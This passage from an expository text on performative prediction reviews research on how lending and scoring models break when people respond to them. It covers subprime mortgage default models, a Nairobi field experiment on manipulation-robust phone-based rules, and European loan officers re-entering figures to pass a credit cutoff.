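The convergence theorem requires responses to be weak and gradual. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removes that requirement by letting the lender pick at random among several models.

Farina and Perdomo start from online algorithms, which update a model as each new case arrives. The regret of such an algorithm is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight for the same data. For many common losses, standard methods guarantee that regret per round shrinks towards zero. One is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model slightly in the direction that would have reduced the latest loss. They prove that any algorithm with this guarantee reaches stability whatever the distribution map. After T rounds the lender has T models and picks one at random for each new decision.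 On average over the data this mixture produces, no single model would beat it by more than the regret divided by T.

The proof is short because the existing guarantees already hold against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the next case. A population that adapts to the model is at worst such an opponent. The only other source of error is random variation in which cases turn up, and this averages out.

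Suppose the school in the earlier example retrains on all its past results instead of only the latest. Its predictions are then 0%, 100%, 50%, 67%, 50%, 60%, 50% and 57%, and the swings shrink toward zero. In the long run, half of its models predict exactly 50%, which leads to no help, and the other half predict slightly more, which leads to help. Half of the students drop out overall, so no fixed prediction fits the data better than 50%.

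Farina and Perdomo extend the result to several institutions whose models affect the same people, and to people who respond to the whole history of past models. Both extensions matter for lending because applicants deal with many lenders and take time to learn.

Randomising may be legally problematic, as Podimata noted of randomised approvals, but a lender that wants one stable model for everybody may be unable to find it. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that, once responses exceed the limit in the convergence theorem, computing such a model is PPAD-hard, which means it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game.

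### Why stability doesn't make decisions good

The lender that predicted 20 defaults per 1,000 loans had a stable model, and its prediction was right. But 10 of those 20 borrowers defaulted only because the prediction led the lender to charge a higher interest rate. The lender's data would not show this, because no borrower in the group received the lower rate, so retraining would give the lender no reason to change anything.

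Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a stable model can be as bad as possible even at prediction. Such a model can be calibrated in every subgroup checked, so that 30% of the people it gives a 30% risk have the outcome. It can still explain none of the variation between people and have the highest performative risk of all the models compared.

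Suppose, as an extreme case, that borrowers always default at exactly the rate the lender predicts. If the lender predicts 50% for everyone, half of them default, the forecast is perfectly calibrated and retraining changes nothing. Yet its average squared error is 0.25, the highest possible here. The error is zero if the lender predicts 0% and nobody defaults, but also if it predicts 100% and everybody does. A lender that chose its model by accuracy alone would have no reason to prefer the 0% forecast to the 100% one, so even an optimal model is only as good as its loss function. Perdomo notes that the loss can reward a model for bringing about better outcomes as well as for predicting them accurately, but someone has to decide to include that reward.

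### Subprime mortgages, 1997–2006

The American mortgage market is a real case in which people changed their behaviour and broke a model. In the decade before the financial crisis, lenders securitised a growing share of their subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit records), meaning that they sold the loans to investors in pools, as securities. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, argue that securitisation changed how lenders chose borrowers. The figures below come from the paper's January 2009 draft.

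They distinguish two kinds of information. Hard information is recorded as numbers or fixed categories, such as the borrower's FICO credit score or the size of the loan as a share of the home's value. Soft information is a person's judgement that is difficult to record. The University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis*, a summary of the research, gives the examples of how secure the applicant's job is and whether they expect large expenses. A loan officer may learn this in an interview, but an investor can't verify it and so won't pay more for a loan because of it.

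Suppose an interview costs the lender $200 and saves it an average of $500 on a loan that it keeps. If the lender expects to sell 30% of its loans, its expected saving is $350, so it conducts the interview. At 85%, the expected saving falls to $75 and the lender skips the interview. Lenders securitised roughly 30% of new subprime loans in 1997 and 85% in 2006.

In a hypothetical pool of 100 applicants with the same credit score, 80 have a 5% risk of default and 20 have a 40% risk. If interviews identify 15 of the risky applicants and the lender refuses them, it makes 85 loans and about 6 default, or 7%. Without interviews, it makes 100 loans and about 12 default. A model trained on the first group of loans would predict a 7% default rate for the second instead of 12%, even though every credit score is accurate.

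Rajan and colleagues looked for signs of this in a database of securitised subprime loans, first checking how closely interest rates followed hard information. The credit score and the loan-to-value ratio explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates on new loans in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006. Lenders also distinguished less between borrowers with the same score. Among scores from 500 to 599, where personal judgement should matter most, the spread of interest rates shrank by about 6.8% a year, compared with 2.5% for higher scores.

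They then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold about 35% of subprime loans on average. Its inputs included the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, loan type and whether the borrower had documented their income and assets. They used it to predict which loans from 2001 to 2006 would default within two years. It predicted too few defaults in every year, and the error grew. For loans issued in 2004, it predicted a default rate of about 6%, but 13.9% defaulted.

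For the last two years they also tried two more generous versions. The first refitted the model each year to all earlier loans. The second also included the change in house prices in the borrower's state over the following two years, which nobody could have known when making the loan.

| Loans issued in | Model fitted to 1997–2000 | Refitted each year | Refitted, with later house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
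| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

The numbers are percentage points by which actual defaults exceeded predicted ones. The middle column is in effect a test of retraining, which removed a little over 40% of the error but didn't keep up with changes in the market. The test overstates how much retraining could have helped, because a lender at the start of 2005 couldn't yet have known how loans from 2004, or most loans from 2003, would turn out over two years. The rating agency S&P didn't make a large correction to its own model until November 2007, when it raised predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%.

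Falling house prices explain much of the error for loans made in 2005 and 2006, as the last column shows. They can't explain the error for loans made in 2004 and earlier, because national prices had not fallen over the first two years of any of those loans.

The pattern of errors also fits the explanation. The errors were larger for borrowers with low scores and high loan-to-value ratios. From 2003 they were also larger for loans with little documentation than for fully documented ones, even though both kinds were concentrated in much the same neighbourhoods. As a control, Rajan and colleagues predicted defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000 using only earlier loans. Lenders' incentives had changed little by then, and the average error was close to zero.

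Borrowers might have gamed their credit scores, which would also have made loans at a given score riskier over time. The team tested this by following scores after the loan, since an artificially raised score should soon fall back. Such falls were more common among borrowers with high scores, whereas the model's errors were largest among those with low scores. The falls were also equally common for loans with and without full documentation. This indirect evidence suggests that borrowers' gaming of credit scores was not the main problem.

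Cheaper funding is another possible explanation, since it would let lenders accept riskier borrowers. The draft argues that lenders would then have charged those borrowers more, so the range of interest rates at a given score should have widened, but it narrowed.

The study's main weakness is that it lacks figures on how many loans each lender sold. It compares years using market-wide totals, so the apparent effect of securitisation could partly reflect other things that changed steadily between 1997 and 2006.

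### The dispute over the 620 score

Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig tried to get around this problem by comparing borrowers with credit scores just above and just below 620. They argued that investors bought loans more readily at or above that score. A borrower with 621 is almost the same risk as one with 619, so if loans just above the line default more often, the lender must have examined them less carefully. They found that these loans did default more often, as The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis* recounts, and concluded that lenders took less care over loans they expected to sell.

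Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, accept that lenders changed their screening at such cutoffs, but reject the prospect of selling the loans as the reason. Their loan records show the change in screening even where the chance of a sale is the same on both sides of the cutoff. If a lender is as likely to sell a loan at 619 as at 621, the prospect of a sale can't explain why it screens the two loans differently. An earlier working paper version traces the cutoff to guidelines issued to lenders by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages.

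Keys and colleagues replied that this evidence wrongly combined loans sold to private investors with loans sold to those two companies, and that the 620 rule applied only to loans with little documentation. Bubb and Kaufman maintained their objection in the 2014 version.

The objection seems strong about the cutoff. It removes what would have been the best evidence that securitisation was the cause, but it doesn't affect the comparison of default models over time, which doesn't use the 620 line. Under either account, lenders decided how carefully to examine an applicant based on a number in a guideline or a buyer's rule of thumb.

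### Models also fail without securitisation

Kiefer and Mayock (2020) make a broader challenge in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, using records of millions of mortgages issued between 2004 and 2016, including loans that lenders had kept. They trained models on loans from some years and tested them on loans from others. Both the standard statistical method and machine learning could be very inaccurate, even for loans issued after 2008, when sales to private investors had almost stopped.

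Their explanation is that a borrower's record on the day of the loan poorly predicts the later events that trigger default, and that the relation between the two changes with the economy. For example, people who borrow heavily because they expect house prices to rise will be safe in one decade and in trouble in another. Training on a mixture of good and bad years generally made the standard method more stable, but did little to stabilize the machine-learning method they tested.

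A default model's failure therefore does not by itself show that lenders changed their behaviour. Rajan and colleagues' argument depends on the details, especially the narrowing of interest rates at low scores and the larger errors for undocumented loans. An economic downturn could produce the larger errors if undocumented borrowers were more fragile, but it would not obviously narrow interest rates. Most plausibly, less careful lending made an already unstable model worse, but it is uncertain by how much, because the 5 or 6 points left in the last column of the table may include the effects of other economic changes.

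### How well the mortgage case fits the theory

The case matches the basic idea of performative prediction, because investors' reliance on certain data changed what that data meant. The formal framework fits less well, because its distribution map assigns one population to each model, so the same model has to produce the same data whenever a lender uses it. In the mortgage market, the big change was that lenders sold a larger share of their loans. Lenders would therefore have had less reason to hold interviews in 2006 than in 1997 even if every investor had used the same model throughout.

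Lenders were also responding to what buyers in general would pay for, and many investors and rating agencies used models of their own, so no single model was in a loop with its own data. Rajan and colleagues measured the errors of a model they had reconstructed themselves. Nobody had made loans with it, so its use can't have caused its errors.

Farina and Perdomo's version for populations with a memory comes closer to the subprime case, since it lets the data depend on the past in any way. But it guarantees only that no single fixed model would have done much better on average over the whole period. That guarantee would have been of little use to an investor in 2006, because a model that fitted the average year from 1997 to 2006 would have predicted far too few defaults in the final year.

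The case is also a warning about relying on a human reviewer. Lenders could still have interviewed applicants, but many no longer gained much from doing so because investors based prices on hard information. This weakened the check that had made the hard information reliable.

None of this measures how strongly people respond to the model itself. To measure that, researchers would have to change the weights in a model in use, keep everything else the same, and see how the people it scores respond.

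## A field experiment in Kenya: phone users rewarded by a predictive app

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight ran a field experiment in Nairobi for *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (*American Economic Review*, 2026). They built a smartphone app that recorded how 1,557 people used their phones, predicted something about each person from the records, and paid people according to the prediction. Because they assigned the payment rules at random, they could measure how people responded to particular weights in those rules. As far as they knew, they were the first to estimate a rule designed to account for gaming, put it into use and test it on people with a real incentive to game it.

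The app imitated digital credit, in which a lender runs data from an applicant's phone through a model to decide whether to approve a small loan. An estimated 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. Lenders already had trouble with gaming. The October 2025 version of the paper cites a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who spent months using 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's formula, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished. Ordinary customers were adapting too. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, getting larger digital loans was among the top five reasons people gave for saving in mobile money accounts, though if the savings are real, these customers may have improved their finances rather than gamed the model.

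Financial regulations prevented the team from making loans, so the app instead predicted traits such as income and intelligence and paid out cash. Its formula alone determined each reward, so the app had autonomy over small sums of money.

### Three kinds of challenge

The Busara Center for Behavioral Economics recruited smartphone owners from lists it had used for earlier experiments and from market centres in Nairobi. At an intake session, staff explained what the app would record, installed it and gave participants a survey on income and education that included a nonverbal intelligence test. The app then ran in the background. The team turned the app's records into more than 1,000 inputs, such as the number of evening calls, the average battery level and the share of time spent near the study site.

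Each Wednesday the app offered every participant a new challenge, which ran until the following Tuesday. The app paid in Kenyan shillings, each worth about one US cent.

In control weeks, participants received a small fixed sum and didn't have to do anything, so the team could record their natural behaviour.

In a simple challenge, the app paid for one behaviour, for example 12 shillings for each incoming call. The team chose both the behaviour and the rate at random, and a few participants lost money for each action instead of gaining it. Suppose people normally make 30 calls a week, and those offered 2 cents a call make 34. Because the offers were random, the team can attribute the four extra calls to the money rather than to talkative people choosing that challenge.

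In a complex challenge, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings ($10) if it guessed that the participant had a certain trait, such as a high income. It guessed using a rule with at most three inputs. The team did not tell participants in advance which behaviours would come up. It randomly assigned them either a standard rule or one adjusted for gaming, and either kept the assigned rule secret or disclosed it. Participants who were shown the rule saw the formula in plain words and could move sliders to see what they would earn. After seeing the formula for a trait, they never got a challenge with a secret rule for that trait.

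The first 19 weeks supplied the data for estimating manipulation costs. Complex challenges followed for eight weeks between November 2019 and January 2020, with a break over Christmas. A server failure erased the data for one of those weeks.

### What it costs to change a habit

The team assumed that each additional change in a behaviour costs more than the last. If c is the manipulation cost of a behaviour, shifting it by n units costs ½cn². A person who earns β per unit keeps going until the next unit costs as much as it pays, which happens when cn = β. The behaviour therefore shifts by

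n = β/c

The team could calculate c from the simple challenges because it chose β and observed n. In the invented example, paying 2 cents a call led to four more calls, so c is 2/4 = 0.5. The actual estimate for outgoing calls was 0.48.

| Behaviour | Estimated c | Cost of ten more in a week |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 2 cents |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 2 cents |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 24 cents |
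| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 56 cents |
| Getting texts from one more person | 6.04 | $3.02 |

Most of these estimates are what one would expect. Texts are easier to change than calls, and c is more than twice as high for incoming calls as for outgoing ones. For average call length, c is above 3 million, which means only that the team detected almost no response. The estimation method deliberately pushes uncertain values of c upwards, so that weak evidence of gaming leaves a rule close to the standard one.

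The responses to the simple challenges were jointly significant (p < 0.001), but many of the individual estimates were noisy. An extra cent per text led to about 25 more texts a week, with a standard error of 16. Some payments also affected other behaviours. When the app paid people for missed incoming calls, they sent more texts, perhaps to ask contacts to call them. The final model leaves out these side effects because the team couldn't estimate most of them precisely.

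Participants who described their technical skills as advanced found it only 9% easier to change their behaviour than others did, a small gap given that Bambauer and Zarsky expect better-educated people to be better at gaming. Most of the variation between participants was unrelated to technical skill. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

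### Fitting the rule to the behaviour it will cause

The standard way to build an income rule is to find the weights that best predict income from behaviour in the control weeks. For this the team used LASSO, a form of linear regression that drops weak inputs. Their own method, which they call strategy-robust, replaces each person's natural behaviour x with x + β/c, the behaviour that a weight of β would produce. For a single input, it chooses α and β to minimise the average of

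(y − α − β(x + β/c))²

Here y is the payment the person ought to receive and α is a fixed amount. The weight β appears twice, like θ in Perdomo and colleagues' performative risk, but in this case the team can use the manipulation costs to estimate the distribution map and calculate what data any set of weights would produce, without trying every set on real people.

If everyone shifted by the same amount, a lender could subtract that amount from every score and predict as well as before, although people would have wasted some effort. Gaming damages prediction because c varies between people, as in Frankel and Kartik's model. In the Kenyan data, the behaviours that were easy to change on average also varied most in how much different people changed them. The method therefore tends to put less weight on these behaviours.

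The table shows how the weights for income changed, in cents per action. The last two columns divide each weight by its cost to give the expected weekly shift for a typical person.

| Input | Standard weight | Adjusted weight | Shift under standard rule | Shift under adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 | −11.3 | −3.1 |
| Texts received | 0.065 | 0 | +1.8 | 0 |
| Evening texts, sent or received | 0 | −0.121 | 0 | −2.1 |
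| Calls made | 0.625 | 0.542 | +1.3 | +1.1 |

High earners in the sample made more calls and sent fewer texts. The adjusted rule keeps most of the weight on calls but cuts the weight on texts sent by nearly three quarters. It also replaces incoming texts with evening texts, which are about 50% harder to change.

These weights are tiny. A hundred extra calls in a week would earn a participant 63 cents under the standard rule, so nobody could get close to $10 by pretending to be rich. The typical shifts in the table raise the payment by only about 5 cents. If gaming seriously damaged the income rule, the damage would have to come from a minority who responded far more strongly than the typical person.

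The method can also make use of gaming ability when the people who deserve high payments find gaming easier. In one simulation of this case in the published appendix, the standard rule's average squared error fell from 24.6 in training to 20.5 in use, while the adjusted rule's error was 10.4. When the deserving people found gaming harder, the standard rule's error rose to 80.1, compared with 29.5 for the adjusted rule.

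### A simulation of retraining

Many companies deal with gaming by keeping their decision rule secret and retraining it when it stops working. Björkegren and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation, with parameters they chose to illustrate a case where manipulation matters a lot.

The outcome is 0.2 + 3x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃, plus a small random error. The first input is by far the most informative and also the easiest to change. For half of the people, the three inputs have manipulation costs of 1, 2 and 4. For the other half, these costs are a tenth as large. The lender knows these figures but not which half anyone belongs to.

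A standard rule trained on ungamed data recovers the weights almost exactly. Its average squared error is 0.25, which is just the random part of the outcome. Once the lender uses the rule, people with high costs raise x₁ by 3/1 = 3, which adds 9 to their predictions. People with low costs raise it by 3/0.1 = 30, which adds 90. Squaring and averaging these two errors gives about 4,100, and the simulation gives 4,198. A lender that ignored all three inputs and predicted the average outcome for everyone would have an error of only about 10.

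| Rule | Error in training | Error in use |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Retrained once | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Retrained twice | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Adjusted for gaming | 7.27 | 6.86 |

Retraining moves the weight away from x₁, which gaming has made uninformative, and puts 2.84 on x₂ and −2.34 on x₃. People then game those inputs instead. Since nobody changes x₁ any more, it looks reliable again, and the next round of retraining restores the original rule. After a thousand rounds, retraining still alternates between two bad rules, with errors of about 8,400 and 1,100. Each new rule fits the latest data well, so a lender that checked only the fit would miss the problem.

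The adjusted rule has weights of 0.29, 0.50 and −0.01. Its fixed amount is −0.94 instead of 0.2, which cancels out the average inflation from gaming. It predicts only moderately better than a rule that ignores the inputs, and much worse than the standard rule would if people didn't change their behavior. A lender that compared the two rules on historical data would see an error of 0.25 for the standard rule and 7.27 for the adjusted one, and would wrongly choose the standard rule.

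Retraining does much better if the lender keeps all its old data, as the school did in the version of Farina and Perdomo's method described earlier. In the published appendix, the error then falls from 4,198 to 1,491, then to 10.1 and 8.6, and settles at 7.19, nearly as low as for the adjusted rule. In this case, anticipating gaming helps the lender mostly by avoiding the large errors of the first two rounds. If loans take a year to default, those rounds could easily bankrupt it.

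Retraining also had much less dramatic effects when the team simulated it with the costs measured in Kenya. The retrained rule came close to the adjusted one after about four rounds, then got worse. The decline was small for income, but for intelligence the rule ended up performing worse than before any retraining.

Standard retraining could also move a lender away from the adjusted rule it had adopted, just as it moved Frankel and Kartik's lender away from a weight of 0.59.

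### What disclosure cost

The team measured accuracy in the real challenges by comparing what the rule paid each participant with what that person should have received. For income, people in about the top tenth should have received $10, and others proportionally less. For a yes-or-no trait, the right payment was $10 or nothing. The errors below combine eight traits and are root mean squared errors, meaning the square root of the average squared gap between the two payments.

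| | Standard rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if nobody gamed | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Actual, rule secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Actual, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |
| Model's forecast for disclosure | $7.78 | $4.02 |

When the rules were secret, the two were about equally accurate, and the adjusted rule's small advantage could be due to chance (p = 0.089). Disclosure increased the standard rule's error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points). When both rules were public, the adjusted rule did significantly better than the standard one (p = 0.021).

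The paper puts the loss from disclosure with adjusted rules at 9.3%, with a standard error of 4.2 points. This figure compares the public adjusted rule with the secret standard one, so it suits a lender that now keeps a standard rule secret and is considering both adjusting it and making it public. The adjusted rule's own error was about 11% higher when the rule was public than when it was secret.

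The appendix published in August 2026 reports the same errors as the October 2025 text, so the percentages are also the same. The July 2023 version, then called *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, reported the two losses in accuracy as 17% and 6%. The adjusted rule lost much less accuracy in both versions, but the exact size of the loss evidently depends on how the team analysed the data.

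For income alone, the public standard rule had an error of $3.68 and the public adjusted rule had an error of $3.48. Each figure comes from fewer than a hundred weekly observations, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495).

Participants seemed to use the formulas. About 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction when the team disclosed the rule, compared with only 39% when it kept the rule secret. People who knew only that the app would reward them for seeming rich tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, although that estimate is very noisy. They may have guessed the rule wrong, like the simulated borrower in Ghalme and colleagues' study. But the control weeks came earlier in the experiment, so other changes in phone use could also have contributed.

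One check in the appendix casts some doubt on the 23%. Many participants in the complex challenges had already been paid for some of the same behaviours in simple ones, so the team repeated the analysis without them. When the rules were public, the adjusted rule still did better, with an error of $4.11 compared with $4.68 for the standard rule. However, the standard rule's error was higher when it was secret, at $5.12, so disclosing it doesn't seem to have made it less accurate in this smaller sample. The $5.12 is imprecise, with a standard error of 45 cents, so the check doesn't refute the main result. But it suggests that the benefit of adjusting a public rule is better established than the loss of accuracy from publishing a standard one.

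The model's forecast for the standard rule was also far too pessimistic, at $7.78 instead of $4.64. One reason may be that payments stopped rising at $10, while the simulated participants kept gaining from every extra text. The team argues that the method works mainly by avoiding weights that would lead to a lot of gaming, and that it may not need precise cost estimates to do so. It does need a reasonable figure for how much people differ in gaming ability beyond what technical skill explains. The team chose this figure partly by judgement, before it had results from the complex challenges. With the figure set to zero, the model ranked the public rules no better than if it had assumed that nobody games.

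### From phone challenges to loans

The rules were poor predictors even before anyone gamed them. Phone use explained under 3% of the variation in income or intelligence. For intelligence, the correct payment was $10 for people above the median and nothing for the rest. Paying everyone $5 would give an error of $5.00, while the standard rule's expected error without gaming was $4.97. A lender would not use such a weak model, and gaming would reduce accuracy more in a model with more accurate inputs. The team attributes the weak predictions to a small sample of fairly similar people observed for a short time.

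The choice of traits probably made disclosure look more harmful than it would be for a typical trait. The team favoured traits for which the standard and adjusted rules differed noticeably, and it acknowledges that this tends to select rules that are sensitive to manipulation. It added this criterion after registering its plan. Four of the eight traits were measures of phone use or of contacts by phone, such as the number of texts a participant had sent in the first week.

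The stakes were small. Payments in the disclosed challenges averaged between $3 and $4 a week, similar to a typical Kenyan digital loan of $4.80. A reward is worth more than a loan of the same size because it doesn't have to be repaid, so in that respect the experiment may have given people a stronger incentive than a lender would. But a real borrower may be able to get larger loans over time, has months to learn what works and can share tips with friends, while these participants had six days for each challenge. Larger sums would also attract professionals like the man with the 30 SIM cards. Such people had little reason to join a study that paid a few dollars a week.

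Participants had also agreed to join a study that presented the rewards as challenges and, in the disclosed version, showed them how to earn more. A loan applicant who changes their behaviour to mislead a lender may feel guilty or worry about being caught. The Nairobi participants had no reason to feel either, so they may have gamed the app more readily than borrowers would game a lender for the same money.

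Repayment also differs from the traits in the experiment, which the team measured before anyone responded to a rule. Making more calls couldn't raise a participant's recorded income, so the experiment's design made every response to a complex challenge a form of gaming. Borrowers who change their habits to get a loan might become more likely to repay it, for example if they build up real savings. The Kenyan method would need to measure such improvement before a lender could use it for rules that reward savings.

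The team used simple linear rules partly because participants had to read them on small phone screens. Lenders can use models with hundreds of inputs and complicated interactions, which applicants may find harder to understand even with full disclosure. The 2023 version of the paper extends the method to decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, but the field experiment tested only linear rules.

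The team needed 19 weeks of recruitment and simple challenges before it could deploy an adjusted rule, and it paid people every week. A lender would have to do something similar before launching a product, and might have to repeat it if the price of calls or texts changed. Applicants usually apply once and don't take part for months, but this is less of an obstacle than it seems, because the team got almost the same ranking of costs when it used only one randomly chosen week of incentives per person and averaged over many such draws.

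A cheaper option is to ask people to predict how much Kenyans would change various behaviours for money, as the team did with 13 experts and 158 online workers. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs, but in simulations, an income rule based on them still got about four fifths of the expected benefit of the fully adjusted rule. The predictions didn't help with the rule for intelligence.

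A lender could also exclude the inputs that are easiest to manipulate. In the simulations, an income rule that used only the half of the behaviours that were harder to manipulate had an expected error of $3.60 after disclosure, one cent more than the adjusted rule. For intelligence, excluding the easily manipulated inputs did slightly worse than keeping the standard rule. The exclusions were based on the experiment's measurements of how hard each behaviour was to manipulate, but a lender could probably have guessed that texts are easier to fake than long calls. For a rule as simple as the income one, the full trial may not be worth the money. It looks more worthwhile where easily manipulated inputs carry a lot of useful information, or where a lender must explain its decisions and so can't rely on secrecy.

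The experiment compared secret and public rules, but no group had a person reviewing the payments. It therefore measures how people respond to a system that decides alone, and doesn't show how much of the gaming a reviewer would have prevented. The app also recorded calls and texts automatically, so only the participants could change the inputs, and no employee with a sales target entered the figures.

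## A European bank where staff could change the inputs but not the decision

At one major European bank, loan officers with sales targets entered the figures for an automated system that could refuse consumer loans, and they could not overrule a refusal. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) covers 242,011 applications that 5,634 of these officers handled between May 2008 and June 2010.

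The officer typed in an applicant's details, and the system turned them into a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). The rating used only hard information: an outside credit score, facts such as age, the customer's history with the bank, and a financial score based on income, costs, assets and debts. The system refused every application rated worse than the cutoff. An officer could turn down an application that passed, so the bank had given the system autonomy only over refusals. But after a refusal, the officer could change an entry and ask for a new rating. Officers made 1.83 attempts per application on average, and one application took 69.

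The loan officers had good reason to keep trying. Their bonus, worth up to a quarter of their salary, rose with the loans they made and didn't depend on whether borrowers repaid. Improving a rating by one step also raised the fee for a loan, but the average fee for completing a loan was about 20 times that increase, so getting past the cutoff mattered most. The bank also ranked its officers against each other at least once a week.

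The officers ran some risk of being caught, because they had to file documents such as salary certificates and the bank later checked a random sample. But it checked nothing before paying out a loan, and its official records kept only the last attempt for each application. One risk-management system archived all 442,255 attempts, but most officers didn't know this and the bank's risk staff rarely looked at the archive.

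### Five attempts at one loan

Berg and colleagues give the example of a customer who applied for €4,000 on 4 May 2009, when the cutoff was 11.

| Time | Recorded debts | Monthly income | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03:24 pm | €23,000 | €1,900 | 12 | System refused |
| 4:14:28 pm | €23,000 | €1,950 | 12 | System refused |
| 4:15:00 pm | €10,000 | €1,950 | 11 | Passed, but officer rejected it |
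| 4:15:31 pm | €19,000 | €1,950 | 12 | System refused |
| 4:16:23 pm | €10,000 | €1,950 | 11 | Loan granted |

An honest officer might have discovered that €23,000 was a mistake. But an officer who believed the right figure was €10,000 had no reason to replace it with €19,000, and one who believed it was €19,000 had no reason to change it back. The last four attempts took less than two minutes.

The official records show only a customer with debts of €10,000 and an acceptable rating. If the bank later used these records to train a new model, the model would learn from the false figure. Similarly, Dana's loan officer could raise her score from 56 points to 60 by leaving $800 of card debt off the form. Dana wouldn't need her brother's $400, and she might never find out about the omission.

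### The attempts moved with the cutoff

Until the end of 2008, the cutoff was 14. On 1 January 2009 the bank moved it to 11 because it was worried about the economy, but it left the officers' sales targets unchanged. Applicants with ratings from 12 to 14 could get a loan in December but not in January. The table shows the average number of attempts per application, grouped by the application's first rating.

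| First rating | Attempts with cutoff at 14 | Attempts with cutoff at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 13 | 2.04 | 2.68 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |
| 16 | 2.96 | 2.64 |

In both periods, the number of attempts jumped just beyond the cutoff. After the change, officers made more attempts for applicants rated 12 to 14 and fewer for those rated 15 or 16, who were now further from passing. Nothing else about the rating system or the bonus had changed.

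Officers also made more attempts for larger loans, which paid them more. They made slightly fewer for existing customers, whose ratings depended more on account history that officers couldn't edit. When an application failed at first, the recorded ratio of assets to debts rose from an average of 41% to 58% by the last attempt, while the external credit score hardly changed.

The cutoff still stopped most weak applications. About 35,000 failed on the first attempt, and roughly 16% of those, or 5,600, had passed by their last attempt.

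### Correction or manipulation?

Officers might recheck a form only after a refusal, so refusals would lead to more attempts even if everyone were honest. Berg and colleagues used later defaults to distinguish honest corrections from gaming. If the edits corrected mistakes, loans with the same final rating should default about equally often, however many attempts they took.

| Period and final rating | Defaults, one or two attempts | Defaults, three or more attempts |
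|---|---|---|
| 2008, rating 11 | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| 2008, rating 14 (cutoff) | 7.1% | 12.1% |
| From 2009, rating 10 | 3.9% | 4.3% |
| From 2009, rating 11 (cutoff) | 7.8% | 10.1% |

These are defaults within a year. The differences at the cutoff are highly significant (p ≈ 0.001 or less), while at other ratings extra attempts made no consistent difference. Honest correction can't easily explain this pattern, since officers presumably also make typing errors when entering good customers' data.

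Across all the loans, 1.63 more attempts (one standard deviation) went with a default rate 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher, after controlling for the customer, the loan and the officer. Relative to the average default rate of 2.49%, that is an increase of 10 to 15% according to the paper's introduction, and 12 to 16% according to its results section.

Loans were more likely to default if the officer had reduced the recorded debts or costs, but not if the officer had raised income or assets. An officer needs a document to support a higher income, but can lower the total debt by leaving a debt out. Defaults were also more common when officers made several attempts in quick succession, which suggests that they were trying out numbers instead of looking things up. The first rating predicted default, but the change between the first and last ratings did not.

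Counting attempts misses any officer who entered a false figure the first time. Berg and colleagues checked for such cases by looking for bunching, an unusually high number of first ratings just on the passing side of the cutoff, and found none. But officers who had used the system most in the previous three months made loans that defaulted more often, even when the number of attempts was the same. Berg and colleagues attribute this to practised officers needing fewer tries.

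There is also a hint of this in loans that took only one or two attempts. Their default rate at rating 11 rose by 65% after 11 became the cutoff. The recession probably explains most of that increase, because defaults also rose by 41 to 51% at ratings 8 to 10. But some officers may have needed only one edit to reach the cutoff.

### From the working paper to the article

The 2013 paper reports that officers with little recent success made more attempts. Its regressions show this pattern between different officers, but not when they compare each officer with their own record at other times, so it isn't clear that a few bad months made anyone start editing.

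The published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), describes manipulation as widespread and finds that low performers did more of it towards the end of the year, as one would expect with a bonus based on annual volume. It also estimates that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. A few thousand altered applications can have such a large effect because banks have little equity compared with their lending. A bank with €8 of equity for every €100 of loans would lose 1.5 points by losing an extra 12 cents per €100 lent.

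The article's conclusion is more careful than the working paper's. The working paper says that relying on hard information led to worse loans when officers earned more for volume. It couldn't really show this, because every application went through the same system, which left no comparison group in which officers made the decision. The article concludes only that hard information doesn't solve the problem of staff incentives, a claim the evidence supports well. Berg and colleagues recommend that banks either fix the incentives or build reliable ways to detect false entries.

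### Letting the officers decide

If officers had the final say, they wouldn't need to alter the form, but they might approve the same bad loans openly. An experiment at a large American bank suggests that they would.

Loan officers in the bank's New England small-business unit interviewed applicants and had considerable discretion. In 2005 the bank moved about half of them from a fixed salary to 80% of that salary plus a bonus for lending more money, making more loans and deciding faster. An officer's group depended on which of two old computer systems held their personnel records. The assignment wasn't random, but the two groups had received similar applications and made similar decisions in 2004.

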